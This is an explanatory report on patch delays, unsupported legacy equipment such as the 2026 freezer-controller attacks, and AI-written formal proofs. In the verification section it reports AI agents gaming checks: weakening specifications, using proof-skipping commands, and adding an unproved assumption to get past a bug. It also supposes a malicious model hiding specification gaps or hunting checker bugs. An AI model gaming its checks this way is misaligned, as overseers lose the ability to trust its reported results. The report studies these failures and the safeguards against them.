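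The last few machines take a long time to patch. If 10,000 machines need a patch and half of those remaining are patched each day, it takes about 13 days until only one is expected to remain unpatched. If each halving takes 30 days, it takes about 400 days. An attacker targeting one organisation may need only one machine that its staff forgot to patch.

Real patching doesn't follow this curve exactly. Owners tend to update some machines quickly and leave others for months, and some machines have no patch. If a share u of machines never gets the patch, the formula becomes u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h), and the vulnerable share never falls below u. Forty-seven per cent of the PaperCut installations in Huntress's records had no patch at first. Even if owners of the others had patched with a half-life of one day, half of all installations would still have been vulnerable after four days.

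### Why organisations wait

Installing a patch can take several steps. After updating PHP, for example, administrators have to restart every process that handles web requests and rebuild any packaged copies of their applications that contain the old version. The PHP version they see on the command line may also differ from the one that serves the website. An administrator can therefore install the patch, check the version and still be running the vulnerable code.

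Owners also worry that an update will break something. The best-known example is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its monitoring software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The update contained information for detecting attacks and did not fix a flaw, but failures like this make administrators reluctant to install anything without testing it.

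Waiting to install a patch can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a week of testing avoids a 0.1% chance of a faulty update that would cost $1 million, and that a break-in would cost $5 million. The testing saves $1,000 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the extra week raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.02 percentage points. The extra risk may well be smaller than that for an ordinary flaw on an internal machine, but it is almost certainly larger for a flaw like PaperCut's on a server open to the internet. One testing period for all patches is therefore a poor policy. AI also changes the decision, because faster exploits make each day of waiting more dangerous.

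Early patches may also need replacing. PaperCut released two rounds of patches on the same day, and researchers found several ways to bypass them. Administrators who waited a little could patch once instead of twice, but their servers would be open to attack in the meantime.

Google recommends that organisations deal first with the flaws that attackers are likely to use, instead of trying to patch everything in no particular order. This should help as long as attackers exploit only a small fraction of flaws. Prioritising will become harder if AI lets them exploit many more, because defenders will have less reason to think that any particular flaw can wait.

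### What shortens the delay

Automatic updates remove the wait for a person to act. If every device checks for updates once a day, at random times, those that are switched on and connected will all have a new patch within 24 hours. About 94% of them will still be unpatched after 90 minutes, so automatic updates would do little against the fastest attackers but a great deal against those who need days. An editorial in the Times Leader argues that the US government should require secure automatic updating in the software it buys, and says that many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to patch critical flaws.

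But automatic updates install faulty or malicious code as quickly as they install fixes. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached customers automatically. A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils would also spread faster if nobody checked updates before installing them.

Staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty update. The software maker sends the update to perhaps 1% of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, its faulty update would have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But as Brumley and colleagues pointed out in 2008, attackers can get the patch from the first group and use it to attack machines still waiting for the update. A rollout over several weeks gives attackers far more time than they need. Several hours is a better compromise, because crashes like CrowdStrike's show up within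 minutes. Subtler faults may take days to appear, so makers would have to accept that some will reach everyone.

A software maker could also send out an encrypted patch and release the key later, so that all machines could install it at the same time. This would remove the advantage of receiving the patch first. This method would not help much with open-source software if the fix is already in public source code, as it was for four weeks in the case of Copy Fail.

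Cloud providers can avoid this race for software that they run themselves. N-able had already installed both August fixes for customers who used its hosted version of N-central. A provider can also patch its servers before it announces the flaw, and outsiders never receive the old and new versions to compare. Hosting is probably the largest improvement available for ordinary business software. However, one provider's delay leaves all its customers exposed at once, and Microsoft's backlog of unpatched flaws in products such as Teams shows that such delays happen.

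For software that organisations run themselves, a blocking rule is often the fastest protection. A web application firewall checks each request before it reaches a website and rejects those that look like a known exploit. Because one firewall company can protect many sites, a new rule can take effect on all of them within minutes, without restarting any server. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had rules for the known PHP exploits in place when the flaws became public and gave them to all its customers, including those who pay nothing. Wordfence issued rules to its paying customers on the day of the WordPress patch. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise saw Cloudflare's firewall stop at least one attack.

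Blocking rules only cover methods their writers thought of. An attacker can often rewrite an exploit so that it no longer matches the rule, and AI makes it easy to try many variations. A firewall at the edge of the network also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside. Network World describes a Palo Alto Networks product that is supposed to block attacks on new flaws within hours of their discovery, before a patch exists, but this is the company's own claim. Blocking rules are most useful for gaining a few days to test and install the patch. During the PHP emergency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could neither block attacks nor install the patch to consider taking the system offline.

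Official deadlines make patching a priority for managers who might otherwise put it off. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix one of the WordPress flaws, but it set that deadline on 21 July, four days after the patch was released, so an agency could comply and still be exposed for a week after the release. In May 2026, CERT-In, India's national computer-security agency, asked organisations to fix known exploited flaws on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". That will not be feasible for an organisation that needs 43 days unless it has automatic installation, a quick way to undo a bad update, and an accurate list of its machines.

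Even a 12-hour limit for installing patches would have been too slow for the WordPress probes. It would have had PaperCut servers patched more than two days before the mass attack, at least for owners who had a patch to install.

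## Old equipment that no longer gets patches

Faster patching does little for legacy systems, where a newly found flaw usually stays unpatched for as long as the system runs. An attack on supermarket freezers in France in October 2026 showed the danger, although missing patches seem to have mattered less than people first assumed.

### Why old systems stay in use

Industrial machinery often lasts for decades, and the computer that controls it usually stays in use just as long. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security firm Huntress says in Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* that companies bought these control systems for reliability and long life rather than security. Many companies later connected the equipment to networks so staff could manage it remotely. Companies often leave the firmware, the software built into a device, unchanged for years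 because an update might disrupt operations.

Manufacturers also stop supporting products that customers still use, and some go out of business. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes what happened in 2014 after developers fixed the Heartbleed flaw in web servers. Industrial control systems and network equipment with web interfaces contained the same faulty code. Each manufacturer had to add the corrected version to its firmware, test the result and release it, which took weeks. Customers of manufacturers that had gone out of business never got a fix.

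Even a supported system may be hard to patch. In regulated fields, owners may have to keep using a version with known flaws until its replacement is certified. Patching is also harder without spare machines. A web company can update one of its hundred servers while the others do the work, but a factory with a single control computer has to stop production to update it.

Some owners don't know what software they are running. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The American credit-reporting agency Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one application in an old part of its network. Intruders found that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down on 30 July. According to Murphy and Stone, Equifax relied on its employees to know which software each application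 used. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools, but the company had not acted on it.

### The attack on French supermarkets

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration systems at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, according to Gulf News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*. Fridges and freezers normally warm themselves for about two hours a day to melt built-up ice. Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026) explains that the attackers removed the time limit and switched off the temperature alarms. Some units reached 50°C, and stores had to throw away fresh and frozen food. The Paris prosecutor's office also blamed the attack for about twenty fires, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*.

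Infosecurity Magazine reported that two supermarkets in Haguenau, in eastern France, lost €270,000 worth of goods between them. Intermarché, whose group had at least 300 affected stores, put its losses at tens of millions of euros. That is consistent with the Haguenau figure, since 300 stores would lose about €40 million at €135,000 each. At that rate, all 700 sites would have lost about €95 million, though smaller shops probably lost less. Intermarché said that insurance doesn't cover this kind of incident, according to Boursorama's *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques*.

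Much of the equipment came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, whose controllers manage the fridges and freezers throughout a store. Danfoss said the attack mainly affected three models. IT-Online and Diario TI (2026) give the models' support history.

| Danfoss model | Support | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AK-SC355 | Phased out in 2016 | Replace or isolate |
| AK-SM800 | Ended in May 2021 | Replace or isolate |
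| AK-SM800A | Still supported | Update to version 4.3.1 or later |

Danfoss had fixed one flaw in the AK-SM800A in March 2025 and two more that August, so owners of the newest model had more than a year to install the fixes. In August 2026, researchers at the industrial security firm Claroty showed that an attacker could combine two of the three flaws to switch off the cooling while the controller displayed false temperatures. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also knew of compromised controllers sold under the Copeland and Dixell names, according to Global Security Mag's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026).

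On 21 October ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told the French Senate that the causes were refrigeration equipment connected directly to the internet, poorly protected remote administration and weak passwords. He said the attackers had not used the published Danfoss flaws, contrary to what many people first assumed. His account is the most authoritative so far, but it does not settle the matter. Danfoss had not confirmed exactly how the attackers got in, and Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, blames software flaws.

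If Strubel is right, installing every patch would not have stopped the attackers. An exposed control panel with a weak password is still a vulnerability, but the owner can remove it without the maker's help. ANSSI has advised against connecting industrial equipment directly to the internet since 2014, but Laurence notes in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that it has no power to make supermarkets follow that advice for their freezers. There had also been a specific warning in 2022, when attackers hit AK-SM800 controllers at 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel. Danfoss said that the Israeli shops lacked proper protection.

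French prosecutors suspect a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran rejects the accusation. No published evidence shows that the attackers used AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation, but an ordinary script can do that. The attack is therefore mainly evidence of how little skill an attacker needs against this kind of equipment. Claroty's Amir Preminger called it unsophisticated, although he thought somebody had planned the damage.

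### Disconnecting instead of patching

Censys, a security company that scans the internet for connected devices, measured how owners responded. It could reach 1,825 Danfoss control panels in France on 11 October and 537 three days later, a fall of 71%, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

Censys sorted the panels into three groups: those with all three 2025 fixes, those with only the first, and those with none. Each group shrank by about 70%. If many owners had patched their controllers and left them online, the patched share would have grown, so Censys concluded that owners were taking the controllers off the internet instead. The scans can't show whether anyone patched a controller after disconnecting it.

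The 71% fall in three days was very fast by the standards of patching. It gives a half-life of about 1.7 days, whereas organisations in Verizon's study needed a median of 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw. Owners don't have to test a disconnection or wait for the maker, and disconnecting works on a model that lost support in 2016. It also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, at least when attackers can reach the controller only over the internet.

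But the French owners acted after the damage, and some didn't act at all. About 74% of the French panels lacked at least one fix before the attack. If that share stayed the same, roughly 400 of the panels still online on 14 October lacked at least one fix.

Owners outside France had more warning than French owners but did less, and the number of panels there fell only from 1,166 to 966, or 17%. Infosecurity Magazine places that fall in the three days before the first attack, but Censys's worldwide total for 11 October implies that it came afterwards. The three weeks between the first attack and the second would have been long enough to disconnect every panel. The second attack came on the night of 1 November and hit at least nine European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Second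 wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, counts more than 50 affected stores in Belgium alone.

Some owners probably never got a warning they recognised as meant for them. When industrial equipment connects through a mobile network, the public record for its internet address often names the telephone company instead of the owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that researchers may therefore see an exposed device but have no reliable way to notify its owner. Better AI scanning would not solve this problem by itself, because a defender who wants to help must identify the owner, whereas an attacker needs only the device's address.

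Disconnection also has drawbacks. European shops must keep timed temperature records and have an alarm for abnormal warming, and an internet connection makes both easier. It also lets a technician diagnose a fault without visiting. At one Stockholm supermarket, the November attack began around 2 a.m., but staff didn't notice until hours later, according to Free Press Journal's *Fresh Cyberattack Hits Supermarket Freezers Across Europe, Stores Forced To Dump Food*. An ordinary breakdown at that hour could spoil just as much food in a store that had disconnected its remote alarm. If breakdowns are much more common than attacks, disconnection could increase the owner's average losses.

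A separate thermometer with its own alarm would avoid most of this problem. It could send a message when a freezer warms up but could not change the freezer's settings. It would also have helped during the attack, because the attackers had silenced only the alarms they could control.

### Organisations at the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that invest little in security and depend heavily on old software. These organisations often lack security staff, prompt patching and a reliable list of their machines. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

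Until recently this neglect could be a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on profitable targets, and the risk of arrest deterred some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking a small company takes €5,000 of an expert's time and has a 10% chance of yielding €20,000. The expected return is €2,000, less than the attack costs, so the attacker leaves the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to €500, the same attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defences are no worse.

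Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower costs in this way, let less skilled people launch attacks, and remove some of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers. They therefore think debates about whether AI favours attack or defence matter little to these organisations. People in those debates assume that defenders invest more as the threat grows, but many organisations respond only after a serious attack. If thousands of them then try to hire help in the same year, there won't be enough specialists.

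Defensive AI may also reach these organisations last. Tools that review code spread easily because most programmers use the same few languages. A tool that lists a company's machines or watches its network has to fit that company's own mix of equipment, and someone has to install it and pay for it to run continuously. Murphy and Stone judged in 2025 that AI models also struggle more with restructuring old code than with writing new code. Models have improved since then, but these organisations would still be short of staff.

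So far the evidence for a surge in attacks on weak organisations is mixed. Jérôme Notin, who runs the French government's service for victims of cybercrime, told senators in November 2026 that there had been no tidal wave of attacks. He said AI mainly helps attackers use existing methods, such as fraud, on a larger scale (Alliancy, *Au Sénat, l'Anssi reconnaît les limites de son aide aux collectivités*, 2026).

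The supermarket attack suggests a gap in the economic argument, because nobody is known to have made money from warming the freezers. An attacker who wants to cause damage doesn't need a profitable victim, so a shop's low value to thieves doesn't protect it. Patel points out that such attackers can search for a type of equipment first and learn only afterwards who owns it. A rogue AI system would have little use for a freezer's computing power, but it might attack such equipment to cause disruption or put pressure on people.

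Murphy and Stone propose that each organisation put one senior person in charge of security, with authority to override other priorities in rare cases. The organisation should then list all its digital equipment, measure how long patches take to reach every machine, use AI to review its own code, and consider a supplier's security record before buying. They want governments to let people sue when careless security exposes their data, set a minimum legal standard, and subsidise security audits for small organisations.

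The proposals for organisations are sensible, but they require attention and staff that organisations running outdated equipment lack. The right to sue would not have helped the supermarkets' customers, because the attackers damaged food and stole no data. A minimum standard that banned exposed control panels would have been more relevant. French deputies approved a bill on 17 November that applies European cybersecurity rules to nearly 20,000 organisations, according to Clubic's *Le Sénat va lancer une commission d'enquête sur les cyberattaques*, though the government still had to write the detailed rules.

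### Letting someone else run the defence

An organisation that can't defend itself may be able to pay someone else to do it, by moving to cloud software or by hiring a managed service, in which one team watches many small networks. Murphy and Stone partly agree. They say cloud products get fixes faster than software that customers run themselves, and that weak organisations benefit when their suppliers improve.

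The November attacks give this some support. Zorz reports that the affected stores of the Swedish chain Ica were those outside its central network. This is consistent with central management having protected the others, although they may also have had newer equipment. Professional maintenance was not enough in Belgium, where the installer Sabcobel found about 20 affected units among the hundreds of systems it manages, according to Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident*. Firms that manage refrigeration do not necessarily secure the network as well.

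France's attempt to help its local authorities shows how hard it is to reach the weakest organisations. A government programme gave 715 of them €90,000 each, with €40,000 for an audit and €50,000 for first improvements. This bought 40 to 50 days of expert help, but an authority needed skilled staff of its own to use it, and the smallest had none. François Dégez, speaking for ANSSI, told the Senate that the programme had in effect abandoned the 95% of authorities outside it.

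ANSSI then tried to reach 10,000 to 11,000 authorities through shared public providers of digital services, but Dégez admitted it had probably missed this target. Some authorities lacked the means, the interest or the help to install the tools on offer. Reaching 10,000 authorities at the original €90,000 each would have cost €900 million, so some form of shared service is still the only realistic option. ANSSI says 97% of French communes have no head of IT, so a service that requires IT skills from the customer will miss most of them. A service that arrives already installed has a better chance.

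Shared services also carry a risk, because an attacker who breaks into an IT firm through a tool like N-able's may reach many of that firm's customers. A company can move its email to the cloud, but not the controller that runs its freezers, because the controller has to stay connected to them.

### Separation, gateways and replacement

Network separation means dividing a network so that machines can communicate only where their work requires it. A shop's freezer controller might be able to reach the temperature recorder but not the office computers or the internet. An intruder who enters through an employee's email then has to cross another barrier to reach the controller. If defenders have a 50% chance of stopping the intruder at this extra step, the attack's chance of success halves under the earlier formula.

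Isolating old equipment protects it only if no connection has been overlooked. Preminger says that people often assume refrigeration controllers are on isolated networks when many are directly exposed. A technician may have added a mobile modem years ago without telling anyone. After attackers tampered with controllers at American water utilities, CISA warned in July 2026 that routine scans often miss such modems, according to Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026). Some of those attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Owners therefore have to look for forgotten connections, and AI tools that analyse network traffic could help.

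If an old device needs remote access, its owner can put a gateway in front of it, a newer machine that requires a strong login before it passes anything on. The gateway can also check each command. A gateway for freezers could let temperature readings out but block any command to defrost for more than two hours or to set the temperature above a safe limit. Such rules would have stopped the October attack whether the attackers used a software flaw or a guessed password, and they would work without any change to the controller.

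The gateway is software on the internet, so it needs prompt patches, just as BeyondTrust's remote-access product did. If one company's gateways protect thousands of sites, a single flaw could let an attacker into all of them. The owner is still better off than before if someone installs the patches, because the gateway has a maker that can fix it.

Replacement removes the unsupported device. A year before the attack, Danfoss had advised owners of its old controllers to consider replacing them. Whether replacement is worthwhile depends on the risk. If an owner expects to lose €135,000 of stock to an attack once in 20 years, preventing the attack is worth up to €6,750 a year. A shop could probably get most of that benefit by installing a gateway or disconnecting the controller, and replace the controller when it next renews its freezers. A hospital or water utility has more reason to hurry,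 because a failure could endanger people.

New equipment also has to be kept secure. Many owners of the AK-SM800A, the modern replacement for the AK-SM800, left it exposed and unpatched too. Replacement also takes time and skilled labour. Sabcobel said its affected units needed physical modifications as well as software updates, so technicians had to visit them, and AI can't do much to speed up that work.

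When equipment can't be replaced soon and the source code for its software is lost, AI might help the owners repair that software. Translating readable source code into the machine instructions a device runs discards the programmers' comments and usually most of the names they chose. Analysts can use a decompiler to reconstruct an approximate version of the source. An AI model could then suggest what each part does, look for flaws and propose a small change to the machine instructions, such as a check that rejects an impossible temperature.

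Finding a flaw may be easier than installing the repair. Some devices accept only firmware with the maker's digital signature, which nobody can produce if the maker has closed and its signing key is lost. The owner may have no spare device or original test suite to check the repair with, and a mistake could stop the machine or make it unsafe. The findings might be more useful for writing gateway rules that block attacks on the flaw, because the owner can test and undo those rules without touching the device. An attacker with a copy of the firmware can find the same flaws, and doesn't need a signature or a test suite to exploit them.

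## Software proved free of whole classes of flaw

Developers can sometimes rule out a kind of flaw before they release a program, so nobody has to find or patch it later. Formal verification does this with a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. A correct proof rules out any attack that depends on breaking a property it covers, however capable the attacker, whereas a search with one year's AI model may miss flaws that the next year's model can find. Until recently, these proofs took so much expert work that very few programs had one.

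### What a proof establishes

Suppose a server has a flaw much like Heartbleed. It keeps a message in a buffer, a block of memory L bytes long. When a requester asks for n bytes, the server copies n bytes from the start of the buffer and sends them. If n is larger than L, the server also sends whatever lies next in memory, which may include other people's passwords.

The programmer adds a check that refuses any request where n is larger than L. The specification is "never read past the buffer", or more exactly:

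- for every L and every n, each position the routine reads is at least 0 and less than L

The proof has two cases. If n is larger than L, the routine rejects the request and reads nothing. Otherwise it reads positions 0 to n − 1, all of which are less than L. Every request falls into one of these cases, so the specification always holds.

Tests can't cover every combination of n and L. If both are 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all, so testers try only a few. Suppose the programmer stored n as a number that can be negative. A request for −1 bytes passes the check, because −1 is not larger than L, but the copying instruction may read −1 as 4,294,967,295. Testers might not think to try a negative request, but the proof would fail because its second case is false when n is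 negative.

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. A routine proved never to read past the buffer may still send a private message to anyone who asks, because that specification doesn't cover permission. It may also send old data. If a 10-byte message overwrites the start of a 60-byte one, a request for 60 bytes stays inside the buffer but returns 50 bytes of the earlier message. A routine that refuses every request also meets the specification. To exclude these cases, someone has to specify who may read which message and what the routine must return.

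Programs that check proofs differ in how much of the proof the author has to write. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), the author writes out the proof and a small core program checks every step. In Dafny and Verus, the author writes the specification next to the code and adds hints, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof.

### Landmark systems

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to a few essential functions, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and verified 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof ran to 200,000 lines. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, or about 300 verified lines per person-year.

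The proof has since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*. It now extends to the finished machine code and to confidentiality, meaning that information can't flow between programs without authorisation. The project itself reports that no verified property has been violated since it completed the first proof in 2009, but this claim doesn't cover attacks that those properties leave out.

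CompCert has had a tougher independent test. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a mistake in a compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is correct. Researchers tested several C compilers with Csmith, a tool that looks for wrong translations, and ran it on CompCert for about six years of processor time. According to the seL4 project, the early 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith found no wrong translations. This is good evidence that a proof removes real mistakes, because the same search found them in compilers that had no proof.

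DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers fitted verified software to a quadcopter and to Boeing's Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. When the programme began, its team of hackers could take over the systems remotely, according to DARPA. Later the team had six weeks with the Little Bird and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect. They still failed to get past its defences or interfere with its flight, according to Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the experiment in flight with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* credits verified software with securing the helicopter against attacks in mid-flight.

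The engineers divided the aircraft's software into compartments and relied on seL4 to keep them apart, rather than proving all of the software correct. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers might still have used unprotected Wi-Fi to disrupt the quadcopter's cameras, but could not reach the flight controls or the encryption. In the earlier formula for an intrusion with several steps, the proof raises the chance of stopping the intruder at one step to nearly 100%, even if nobody notices the intruder. A few thousand lines of proved code can therefore limit the harm from flaws in a much larger amount of ordinary code.

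### Where verified systems have failed

Attackers and testers get round proofs by finding flaws in the parts of a system that the proofs don't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers work together as one service. They found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return wrong results.

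*Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017) describes a search of more than eight months that found no bugs in the verified protocols. All 16 bugs it found were where the verified parts met something else: in the specifications, in the tools, or in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified program to the operating system. MIT's lecture notes on these results, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too little. For example, it may leave open whether a repeated request takes effect only once. A verified payment system could then pay twice when a customer's connection drops and their computer resends the request.

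A verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, had the same weakness in 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs with unusual inputs. They produced no memory errors in the library's own code but exposed two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The other, in a part that nobody had verified, let an attacker make the program stop working. Attackers can exploit flaws that the proofs don't cover, but knowing what the proofs leave out shows defenders where to look.

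A proof about software also assumes that the processor behaves in a certain way. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching, on a detailed model of the RISC-V processor design. Under the official RISC-V specification, processors start in a mode where the kernel must help record which parts of memory programs have used. The kernel lacked the code to do this, but nobody had noticed because the emulator used to test xv6 started in a different mode.

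The official model also had a mistake that let one simulated processor accidentally restore access to memory that another had just taken away. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reported this, and the model's developers agreed the problem was real. They also compared their model with the emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. These comparisons are tests, so the model may still differ from real hardware in cases nobody has tried.

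A proof can also miss side channels, which reveal secret data through a side effect of the computation, such as how long it takes. Suppose a login routine compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, so it meets a specification that mentions only the answer. But an attacker who measures the time can tell how many letters matched before the routine stopped. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from 209 billion to 208. Spectre, a group of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, also leaks data through timing. A proof can rule out such leaks only if its model of the processor includes timing.

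Even a perfectly verified login system lets in an intruder who has a stolen password. Verification would have stopped few of the password incidents in Verizon's data, but exploited flaws caused more than twice as many incidents.

### How AI changes the cost

Writing the proof used to be most of the work in verifying software, and AI models are well suited to it. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model's wrong attempts waste computing time but do no other harm. By contrast, a person usually has to read a patch to know whether it is right.

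*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes one such system, called Aria:

1. An AI agent writes a complete proof.
2. The checker tests it. If a step fails, the agent receives that step and a statement of what remains to be proved.
3. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times.

Aria also rejects work in which the agent cheats, either by using Coq's command for accepting a statement without proof or by leaving out the theorem it was supposed to prove. With these checks, the agent wrote all the proofs for Iris, an expert library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once.

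Proof checkers can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the checker Lean accepting a tiny false proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. An AI agent that tries thousands of proofs might find such a bug by accident, and a malicious one could look for one. Lean (2026) lists several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, that can recheck the same proof, and a false proof would then have to pass all of them.

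### What AI has proved so far

The largest comparison is *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding means giving an AI model a formal specification and asking it for a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
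| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Models probably do best in Dafny partly because its solver does much of the proving, although the problems also differ between languages. On an older Dafny test that requires only proofs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But these figures are more than a year old, and the models were given the specifications. *VERINA* (2025) sets 189 programming problems that require the code, the specification and the proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses problems from real software projects.

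Results on existing systems software have improved too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about FSCQ, a verified file system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on seL4. Experts working with the system had to do 71% less proof-writing on average. Both tests used theorems that people had already chosen and proved, so each theorem was known to have a proof.

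The verified zlib went further, because an AI agent wrote the program as well as the proofs. The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. The project's slides describe the conversion as autonomous, but *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 AI sessions over two months under Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers. The theorem covers only files that the library itself compressed, while an attacker would send a specially crafted file. For such files, protection against memory errors comes from the Lean language rather than the theorem.

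The most ambitious result is the xv6 proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan, and AI agents wrote the proofs.

| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | about 25 person-years | two researchers and AI agents, 102 days |

If both researchers worked every day, they spent 0.56 person-years, about a 45th of the time seL4 took. This comparison exaggerates AI's contribution. The seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on Iris and an existing model of the processor. xv6, a teaching kernel, is also much simpler than a commercial one. But the xv6 proof covers the assembly and boot code, which the first seL4 proof left out.

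The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including one in a user program. One bug could let a processor keep running an earlier program's instructions after the kernel had loaded a new program. Some of the others could crash the kernel.

Proofs also need maintenance, since a patch to the program can break its proof. The xv6 proof is easily broken because it covers the exact machine code, and almost any change to the program moves addresses throughout that code. Agents repaired the proofs after each of 26 updates, usually within several hours, which is quick compared with the weeks organisations take to install patches. But attackers may need less than four hours to build an exploit, so an urgent patch might have to go out before its proof is ready.

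The agents still depended heavily on the two experts, who wrote 6,058 prompts totalling about 160,000 words. The agents were good at completing proofs but poor at finding the right concepts. When they tried to verify the file system, for example, they reasoned about the raw contents of the disk until the experts made them define files and directories. Several times an agent spent days adding theorems without getting closer to the goal. The experts then threw the work away and started again with a more precise request.

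### Who writes the specification

Once AI can write proofs, the specification becomes the most important part for people to check. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier, or weakened it until it meant nothing. One agent altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a real bug it had not recognised. The researchers reduced the problem by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files and telling agents which files they could change.

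They also relied on a single theorem about the whole system. For instance, if someone types "echo hello world", the console may print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. A mistake in an intermediate specification will usually make the final proof fail, so people can concentrate on the final theorem.

Even that theorem can rest on a false assumption. Near the end of the project, the researchers learned that their proof of safety after a power failure assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. A real computer restarts with whatever was on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

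Even in the final version, the theorem about the console depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor, whereas the kernel itself has only 6,657 lines. Other projects can reuse the processor model, though, and the part that defines correct behaviour is only about 1,600 lines long. Still, for a small program, checking the specification may take as long as checking the code.

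An owner could ask a second AI model to review the specification, or to look for bad programs that would satisfy it. That would probably catch a routine that sends private messages to strangers. It works less well when the correct behaviour depends on wishes the owner has never written down. If one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect all three. A malicious model could leave a gap in the specification and still supply a valid proof.

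### Memory-safe languages

Programmers can get part of this protection without writing any specification. A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing memory outside its proper bounds. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after releasing it. The compiler would reject mistakes like the curl flaw in which the library kept an old pointer. Rust also checks positions in a buffer while the program runs and normally stops the program if one is out of range. An attacker may still be able to cause a crash, but can't use the mistake to read a password.

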